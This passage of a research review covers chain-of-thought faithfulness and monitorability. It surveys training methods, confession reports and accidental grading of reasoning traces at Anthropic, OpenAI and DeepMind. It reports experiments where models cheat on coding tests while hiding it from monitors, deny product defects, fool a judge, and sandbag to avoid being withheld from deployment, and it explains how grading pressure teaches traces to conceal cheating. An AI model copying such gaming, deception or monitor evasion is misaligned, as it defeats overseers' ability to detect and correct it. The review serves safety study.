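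By the end, however, the model reported being influenced almost every time. These reports are informative only if they are rarer when the cue makes no difference. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on influenced and uninfluenced answers, was 68% before reinforcement learning, peaked at 77% and then fell to 57%. Guessing would give 50%. Always reporting influence is correct when the model always follows the cue, but it would be much less useful in ordinary work. The reports also became vaguer. Early ones often named the answer that the analysis supported, while later ones tended to mention only that there was a hint.

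### Counterfactual Simulation Training

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, penalise traces that admit to a false influence as well as those that omit a real one. Their method rewards a trace if a second model, the simulator, can use it to predict how the model that wrote it would answer an altered question.

Suppose the bakery problem offers two answers, 15 and 20, and the user remarks that it must be 20. The model answers 20 with the remark and 15 without it. If its trace presents 20 as the result of the arithmetic, the simulator will predict 20 for the question without the remark, and the trace scores 0. If the trace shows the model working out 15 and then deferring to the user, the simulator will predict 15, and the trace scores 1. A model that would have answered 20 anyway scores 0 if it claims to defer, because the simulator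 will wrongly predict a different answer without the remark.

When a trace scores 0, an untrained copy of the model rewrites it to state the cue's influence. It has up to ten attempts to produce a version from which the simulator predicts correctly. Training then minimises

−R · log p(good trace and answer | question) − 0.4 · R · log(1 − p(bad trace and answer | question)),

leaving out a small constant for numerical stability. The first term makes the good trace more likely and the second makes the bad one less likely. To set the weight R, Hase and Potts also ask the simulator to predict from the question and answer alone. Where the trace turns a wrong prediction into a right one, or the reverse, R is 5.

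They trained gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, and three Qwen3 models with 4, 30 and 235 billion parameters. Their main measure for cues is the geometric mean of how often the simulator detects a real influence and how often it correctly finds none. A simulator that never reported influence would therefore score zero, even if influence were rare. For gpt-oss-120b, this score rose by 35 points on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and by 31 to 48 points on four other datasets. On one of those four, detection of real influence rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%.

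Describing the whole test in the prompt raised the 235-billion-parameter model's score by only 11 points, while training raised it by 36. The model could therefore report some influences without training, but did so unreliably.

Rewriting reached a score of 78% in two hours, while reinforcement learning with the same reward needed more than ten. On cues that neither method had used in training, rewriting scored 81% and reinforcement learning about 67%. Reinforcement learning also lengthened the traces from 137 to 187 words, while rewriting kept them about the same length.

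The training generalised to other cues and other subjects. A smaller model trained on MMLU improved by 28 to 47 points on science, medical and ethics questions. But training worked much less well for cues that argue against an answer, such as a code comment that marks one option as incorrect. Hase and Potts trained the largest Qwen model on four of these cues and tested it on new questions with the same four. Its score rose only from 53% to 57%, although it had fitted the training examples perfectly. For cues in favour of an answer, the score rose from 34% to 72%. The difference is odd because there were only two options, so evidence against one was evidence for the other. Hase and Potts suspect that it arises because language models generally have difficulty with negation.

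With generic alterations, such as asking for the least likely option instead of the most likely one, the gain was about 2 points. On two of the datasets, the simulator improved just as much without reading the trace, so the gain came from more predictable answers rather than more revealing traces. There was no gain on MMLU. The model isn't told which alteration it will face, so its trace may leave out the relevant explanation. In one experiment, the cue appeared only in the altered question, so the model had to guess which cue to discuss.

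Hase and Potts don't try to stop the model from following cues. The training can even encourage the model to follow them, because a trace usually gets the extra weight only when a cue has changed the answer. They chose the value 5 because it kept the influence of cues roughly constant. Higher values could increase that influence, and lower ones could reduce it.

In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last doughnut, and remarks that it probably wasn't. Before training, the model notes this opinion in its trace but bases its answer, "no", on moral standards. After training, it argues in its trace that the act was wrong, then states that it will adjust the response to the user's view, and again answers "no". The cue decided the answer both times, but only the second trace gives a reader enough information to predict what the model would have answered without the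 cue.

### Making the answer depend on the trace

An accurate prediction doesn't establish that the answer came from the trace. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, therefore define faithfulness by the route that information takes from the prompt to the answer. They set three requirements:

- Sufficiency: the trace contains enough information to determine the answer.
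- Completeness: once the trace is known, the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer.
- Necessity: changing the trace changes the answer.

The model that copies its total from a packing slip and then writes textbook steps can meet the first requirement, but it fails the second because a different slip would change its answer without changing its written steps.

Their main measure uses gradients to calculate, for each token, how strongly the loss on the answer responds to a small change in that token's representation. The share of this sensitivity that falls on the prompt indicates reliance on a shortcut, and the share that falls on the trace indicates reliance on the written reasoning. The measure correctly ranked two models that acknowledged hints 89.4% and 54.3% of the time, but a comparison of two models is weak evidence that it works.

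Jia and colleagues then changed reinforcement learning without changing the reward. In their most successful method, CoT Gradient, only positions in the trace contribute directly to the weight update. A second method stops the answer from attending to the prompt during the update, and a third blocks the training signal along that path. A fourth disturbs the prompt's representations so that the model learns not to depend on them too closely.

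They trained a one-billion-parameter Gemma model on arithmetic problems whose prompts included a professor's guess that was right 75% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to follow the guess, often without mentioning it. All four methods made it mention the guess more. To test whether these mentions affected the answer, they changed the guess either in the prompt or in the trace and measured which change moved the answer more. Over ordinary training, the prompt's effect increasingly outweighed the trace's. With CoT Gradient and the two attention methods, the trace had about as much effect as the prompt or more. These three methods therefore changed how the model reached its answer, at least in a very small model.

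The model also did better with CoT Gradient than with ordinary training when the guess was wrong. But in a code-repair task, the models still cheated by writing lookup tables that passed the visible tests, although three of the methods made them disclose this plan in the trace much more often.

The best test of whether disclosure transfers to influences absent from training used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics without hints. When the researchers later added wrong hints, the model followed them about as often as one with ordinary training, but disclosure did transfer. When the model followed a hint, about 90% of its traces contained the hinted value, and explicit acknowledgments held steady, while both became rarer under ordinary training.

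### Rewarding steps that the evidence supports

*FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "faithful" in a different sense. Its model answers questions by combining facts from several documents, and a reasoning step is faithful if the evidence needed to answer the question supports that step. This is closer to step validity than to a true account of the model's computation.

A verifier checks each step against the known evidence. If an attempt scores above its group's average, only the supported steps receive credit. If it scores below, only the unsupported steps are penalised. In the earlier bakery example, every token of a correct attempt received +0.58, but under this rule the tokens of any unsupported step in that attempt would receive 0.

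The reward for the answer also discourages guessing. If the untrained model is right at rate x₀ and wrong at rate y₀, a right answer scores y₀, a wrong answer scores −x₀ and an unnecessary refusal scores 0. An untrained Qwen2.5-7B was right on 59.2% of the questions in MuSiQue, one of the test sets, and wrong on 16.3%. At these rates, answering an answerable question has a higher expected reward than refusing only if the model has at least a 78% chance of being right.

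During FaithRL training, the share of supported steps rose from 51.4% to 82.5%. Two control methods that rewarded only outcomes produced no meaningful improvement. Since FaithRL rewards supported steps, the rise mainly shows that the training did what it was meant to do. On two mathematics datasets that the training had not covered, the gain was 6.5 points.

Gui and colleagues also report fewer wrong answers, due more to the new answer reward than to the step checks. Qwen's average rate of wrong answers across three question sets was 14.4% with ordinary reinforcement learning, 12.0% with the step checks added, 8.8% with the new answer reward and 7.3% with both. Being more willing to refuse can make a model more honest about what it doesn't know, but the researchers did not test whether the supported steps produced the answers.

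### Traces that predict the output

Each method so far targets particular cues, depends on a verifier or restricts how the model updates. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, instead reward any trace that carries information about the output, without using a monitor's verdicts. They aim for monitorability, which is weaker than faithfulness because a trace can help predict what a model will do and still omit some of the model's reasons.

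For each question x, the model writes n traces zₖ, each followed by an output. The reward for trace i with output oᵢ is

(1 / length of oᵢ) · [log p(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log of the average of p(oᵢ | x, zₖ) over all n traces].

Suppose the output is a single token and the model writes four traces. If the output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2 after each of the others, the average is 0.35 and the reward is log(0.8/0.35) = 0.83. If its probability is 0.8 after every trace, the reward is 0, because the trace gives no information about the output that the question didn't. Training focuses on the least informative traces.

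A model could earn this reward by inventing a private code. To discourage that, a penalty keeps the outputs that follow a given trace close to those of the original model. The model can still change which traces it writes.

Anwar and colleagues tested the method on models whose traces had become less useful to a monitor. One had learned to cheat on coding tests while hiding the cheating from a monitor. Another had learned from synthetic documents to deny product defects to customers. Each had a control that was rewarded for every token in its trace. The table gives percentages.

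| Outcome | Before | After | Length control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding: solution cheats | 86.3 | 26.6 | 64.4 |
| Coding: solution works | 11.2 | 48.6 | 26.5 |
| Coding: monitor detects the cheating | 1.4 | 37.4 | 3.9 |
| Customer support: model denies a defect | 55.6 | 24.5 | 15.8 |
| Customer support: monitor detects the deception | 39.5 | 93.1 | 38.8 |

The length control for customer support denied even fewer defects, but mostly because it refused to answer, so longer traces don't explain the improvement in detection. Copying the answer into the trace doesn't explain it either, since removing the copies hardly changed the results.

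In these experiments, the models' behaviour changed as well as their descriptions of it. Anwar and colleagues distinguish revelation, in which the model does the same thing more openly, from replacement, in which it writes a different trace and then acts differently. They combined traces from one coding model with outputs from the other and found that most of the gain in working solutions came from replacement. The trained model wrote traces that the cheating model would also have turned into correct code. The remaining cheating became easier to detect, which is consistent with revelation.

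The evidence on what caused the answers is mixed. Training made the output depend more on the trace in the coding and customer-support experiments, but not on three safety benchmarks, as measured by cutting traces short. In an ethics test with a cue, the share of traces containing a passage that noticeably moved the answer rose from 24% to 32% after training, but the error ranges overlapped widely. The answer favoured by the cue remained about as common. This test did not measure whether the traces mentioned the cue.

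The objective doesn't specify any cues, so it could in principle help with influences that nobody anticipated. After training on science questions, a model whose traces had been shortened regained 56% of the monitorability it had lost on new science questions and 24% of what it had lost on competition mathematics. But the losses were small, about 0.3 and 0.2 points respectively on a four-point scale.

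### Confessions

A model can also report on its conduct after it has answered. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a second output, called a confession, on request. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed them, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the answer. A model can therefore be rewarded for admitting that it cheated without losing any reward it got by cheating.

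The model broke instructions and failed to confess 4.4% of the time, averaged over tests designed to provoke misconduct. This figure depends on how often the model broke instructions as well as how often it confessed. If it broke them in 20% of responses, for example, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations.

OpenAI also trained a model using a weak judge to score both its answers and its confessions. The task required sentences of exactly 12 or 18 words, and the model learned to fool the judge by writing "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. Its confessions still became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all its failures.

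*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains this by arguing that a true confession is an easier way to earn reward than a false one. Suppose an honest attempt at a coding task has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance. Reinforcement learning will favour the trick. A false confession might also fool its judge half the time, but the model can usually prove a true one by pointing to the trick, so honesty earns more reward on average. The argument is plausible for deliberate cheating that leaves evidence, but weaker for influences that the model hasn't noticed or cannot demonstrate, and OpenAI found that most missed confessions came from confusion.

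Confessions generalised to tests outside the training data and worked even when the model wrote no trace. By design, they do not change what causes the answer. Their fixed form also limits them to questions the developers thought to ask.

In a follow-up with an improved training run, Barak and colleagues found that training made the model more likely to state that its misconduct had broken a particular instruction. Results seemed to get worse on one test, in which the model learned that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50% and sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose. Most of the apparent failures were borderline confessions that admitted the wrong answers but not the reason for them. On tests of whether a hint had influenced an answer, a monitor that read the confession often did worse than one that read the trace.

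## Reasoning graded by accident at OpenAI and Anthropic

Several of these methods reward or rewrite a model's trace on purpose. In ordinary reinforcement learning, some developers try to keep the private trace away from whatever computes the reward. They worry that rewarding reasoning that looks good will change the wording of the trace but not the model's behaviour.

Suppose a model at the bakery is right 95% of the time when it copies the total from the packing slip and 80% of the time when it does the sum itself. A right answer scores 1, and a grader that reads the trace deducts 0.2 if the trace mentions the slip. On average, copying openly scores 0.75, doing the sum scores 0.80, and copying without mentioning the slip scores 0.95, so training favours copying without mentioning it. Mentions of the slip would disappear from the traces, and the developer might wrongly conclude that the model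 had stopped using it.

Earlier experiments support this worry. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites findings that penalising particular content in traces can lead models to hide bad intentions while behaving as before. The case against grading is weaker for process supervision in mathematics, where steps can be right or wrong regardless of how they look.

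An ungraded trace is also useful as independent evidence. Anthropic compares its monitoring and alignment audits to a test set, which developers keep out of training so that good results are informative. It warns that supervising traces could distort the results of alignment tests even if the training tasks look quite different from the tests.

### Anthropic's errors

In April 2026, Anthropic reported in a risk update on its model Claude Mythos Preview that a technical error had given the reward code access to the model's reasoning traces in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes (single attempts at a task). In some cases this code included preference models, a type of reward model. The error affected tasks that involved using a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of problems in science, engineering and mathematics. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6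 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic doesn't know whether this significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but thinks it plausibly made the model somewhat better at reasoning opaquely or keeping secrets. The model solved mathematics problems just as well when Anthropic's researchers replaced its traces with paraphrases, so it wasn't relying on a private code for those problems. In a test of whether models could keep an assigned side task secret, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time with long traces, up from about 0% for earlier models. Neither test included a copy of Mythos Preview trained without the error, so the results can't show what effect the error had.

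Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, criticised Anthropic's procedures in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. An earlier error had exposed traces to reward code in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's training samples, near the end of training. Redwood argues that this error should have led Anthropic to change its development process. Reward code also had access to Claude Opus 4's traces, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid this.

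Redwood acknowledges that it is speculating about what happened inside the company. It estimates that a few hours of work would have revealed the larger error, and that a fairly reliable check would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build. It suggests inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward code. If 8% of all inputs contained a trace, the chance of finding none in the sample would be about 1 in 4,000. The same inspection would have had at most about a 1% chance of finding the smaller error. Developers could also change a trace, leave the rest of the attempt alone, and see whether the reward changes.

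Redwood Research does not consider these errors typical of Anthropic's safety work, because Anthropic's risk assessment relied little on traces. It is mainly concerned that similar mistakes will become more likely as AI systems do more of the development work, and more dangerous as the models become more capable. In the same article, it praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' traces out of training.

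### What OpenAI compared

OpenAI later reported the same kind of mistake. It scanned past training runs with a system it had built to automatically detect when training grades a trace. It found that in some runs of released models, the language models grading attempts could see the traces. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. OpenAI showed a draft of its analysis to Redwood, which published its assessment as *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

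OpenAI first tested whether giving a grader the reasoning trace changed its scores. Graders with and without the trace agreed about as often as two graders that both lacked it but had slightly different prompts. Any effect of the trace was therefore too small to distinguish from the effect of slightly rewording the prompt.

OpenAI also measured monitorability across the affected stages of training, using the tests it had introduced in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), and the score stayed fairly constant. OpenAI reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, another affected model, and found no effect on the score. It did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, so the evidence for that model is weaker.

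In further experiments, OpenAI deliberately graded traces on properties such as how confident they sound. Various amounts of reinforcement learning did not change these properties, even though all but one of the experiments graded more samples than were accidentally graded for any released model. OpenAI concluded that the accidental grading was unlikely to have had substantial effects.

### What Redwood could not exclude

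Redwood Research mostly agreed. Its reviewer judged that the analysis removed 80% of the extra concern the news of the grading would otherwise have caused. The evidence against a large effect on traces in general is good, but the evidence against a small effect on a rare and important kind of trace is much weaker.

Suppose that a model mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marks it down only then. The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal while the rest of its traces stayed the same, and the monitorability score might not change. With 1.5% of all attempts affected, this would involve only 15 attempts in every million. (The review gives a figure ten times as high, which is an arithmetic slip.)

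Even the small share of affected attempts could matter because the training was so large. The reviewer thinks that graders with slightly different prompts might disagree 3% of the time, in which case OpenAI's comparison could miss a 1% effect from seeing the trace. The reviewer guesses that training used ten trillion tokens, so 1% of the affected 1.5% would be 1.5 billion tokens. That may be more than were used in almost any published experiment on how reinforcement learning damages monitorability. OpenAI's own experiments partly address this concern, but they tested other properties of traces, and training might remove a rare admission of a bad goal sooner than a confident tone.

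The reviewer estimated about a 3% chance that the grading had taught the models to leave out misaligned goals or other worrying matters. Even then, the traces would probably reveal an attempt to do something harmful. The bigger problem would be losing evidence about the models' goals, and later models trained on their outputs could inherit the problem.

OpenAI answered the reviewer's most important questions by adding information to its report, but it still supported some claims with evidence it did not share. The reviewer found the analysis reasonable for a reader who gives OpenAI the benefit of the doubt, but not at all convincing for one who suspects selective reporting. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers give qualified outsiders access to the raw traces, because nobody else can reproduce the developers' scores without them.

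### Other causes of less informative traces

Traces can become less informative even if a developer never grades them. Both of Redwood Research's articles suggest that other parts of training may matter more than the accidents. For example, Claude sometimes reasons in its output, where the reward applies, instead of in its private thinking. Redwood guesses that this is a larger reason than the accidents why Claude's traces show less of its reasoning than those of OpenAI's models.

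Developers also fine-tune new models on transcripts from older ones, as Anthropic did early in the training of Mythos Preview. Those older models had learned from still older ones, going back to models trained with some incentive to keep harmful content out of their traces. A change in how models write traces could therefore persist after the developer removes its original cause.

Yan and Hewitt (2026) found in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that a flawed reward for the output can be enough to make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. They trained two copies of each of three models on the same prompts. One copy got a reward that matched the instructions and the other got a reward that favoured breaking them, but neither reward depended on the trace. Another language model then read the traces and judged whether the trained model was following the instructions.

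| Task | What the flawed reward favoured | Instructions broken, correct reward | Instructions broken, flawed reward | Monitorability score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 0% | 100% | 0.08–0.31 |
| Compare two equally good responses | Preferring the one from Gemini | 0% | 93–100% | 0.01–0.04 |
| Write code that passes every test | Passing only some tests | 11–15% | 59–67% | 0.00–0.27 |

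The score is roughly the share of violations the monitor detects multiplied by the share of other responses it correctly leaves alone. A monitor that flagged half of all responses at random would score about 0.25, and the average here was 0.13. The traces mostly discussed the instructions in the prompt, while the outputs followed the reward. Scores stayed low as violations became more common, so the experiment is better evidence that the traces never revealed the new behaviour than that they became less informative. Both copies received the same prompts, so the result does not depend on a hint that a model could have mentioned.

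### Pretraining as another influence

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI, November 2026) examines influences on monitorability from pretraining onwards. It uses two indirect measures, which are how well a model can solve problems without a trace and how well it can control what its trace contains. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase this control. Better pretraining and some architectural changes improve reasoning without a trace.

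They measured pretraining quality by perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.2 has a perplexity of 5, and one that gives it 0.8 has a perplexity of 1.25. A model with lower perplexity may be able to answer 15 to the bakery question without first writing down 24. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) also finds that lower perplexity correlates strongly with the ability to work without a trace.

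Redwood Research thinks training against the trace mainly affects whether a model mentions things it doesn't need to write down. Better pretraining can cause a separate problem by reducing how much the model needs to write down, so monitorability may decline even if a developer never grades a trace.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, makes the concern more pressing. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI reported that the model is substantially less monitorable than the company's earlier models and can complete far more tasks without a reasoning trace. Press reports attributed some of this to a looped transformer, which can pass information through the same layers repeatedly before it writes a token, though OpenAI has not fully confirmed this. Such a design would weaken the architectural reason why long calculations have to go through the text.

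Pachocki and colleagues call their two measures imperfect, because a model that can solve a problem without a trace may still write an informative one, and a model that can control its trace may have no reason to do so. They still expect traces to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. OpenAI's steady scores for the accidentally graded models are reassuring about only one possible cause of such a decline, the grading of traces, and only for one part of training.

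### From light grading to heavy grading

The pressure on a trace depends on the share of attempts the grader scores and on how much the trace affects each score. Redwood Research's reviewer assumes that the two multiply. In the accident, the grader scored 1.5% of attempts. If the trace accounted for at most 1% of each score, grading every attempt and letting the trace account for half the score would make the pressure more than 3,000 times as strong. The reviewer knows of no strong evidence against this assumption, but nobody has established that it holds for training at this scale.

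A small experiment at Google DeepMind suggests that more direct pressure on reasoning traces can make them less likely to mention cheating. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the company's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a training run where the reward had access to the traces. The run was not part of any released model. Over the run, the share of cheating attempts whose traces did not mention the cheating rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more common. In a comparable run with the traces hidden from the reward, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant. This comparison is better evidence about the effect of grading than a steady score over one run, though a small run can't show how large the effect would be in a frontier model.

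OpenAI's result shows that brief exposure to a grader whose scores barely depend on the trace need not cause a large, general loss of monitorability, which is useful to a developer that discovers a similar mistake after training. It gives little reason to think that a developer could safely reward traces for looking harmless throughout training. It also does not show that every deliberate reward for traces is harmful, since Anwar and colleagues raised monitorability by rewarding traces for carrying information about the output. The accidental graders were not designed for either purpose, so their effects are a poor guide to what would happen if a developer chose a goal for the traces and trained the model until it met that goal.
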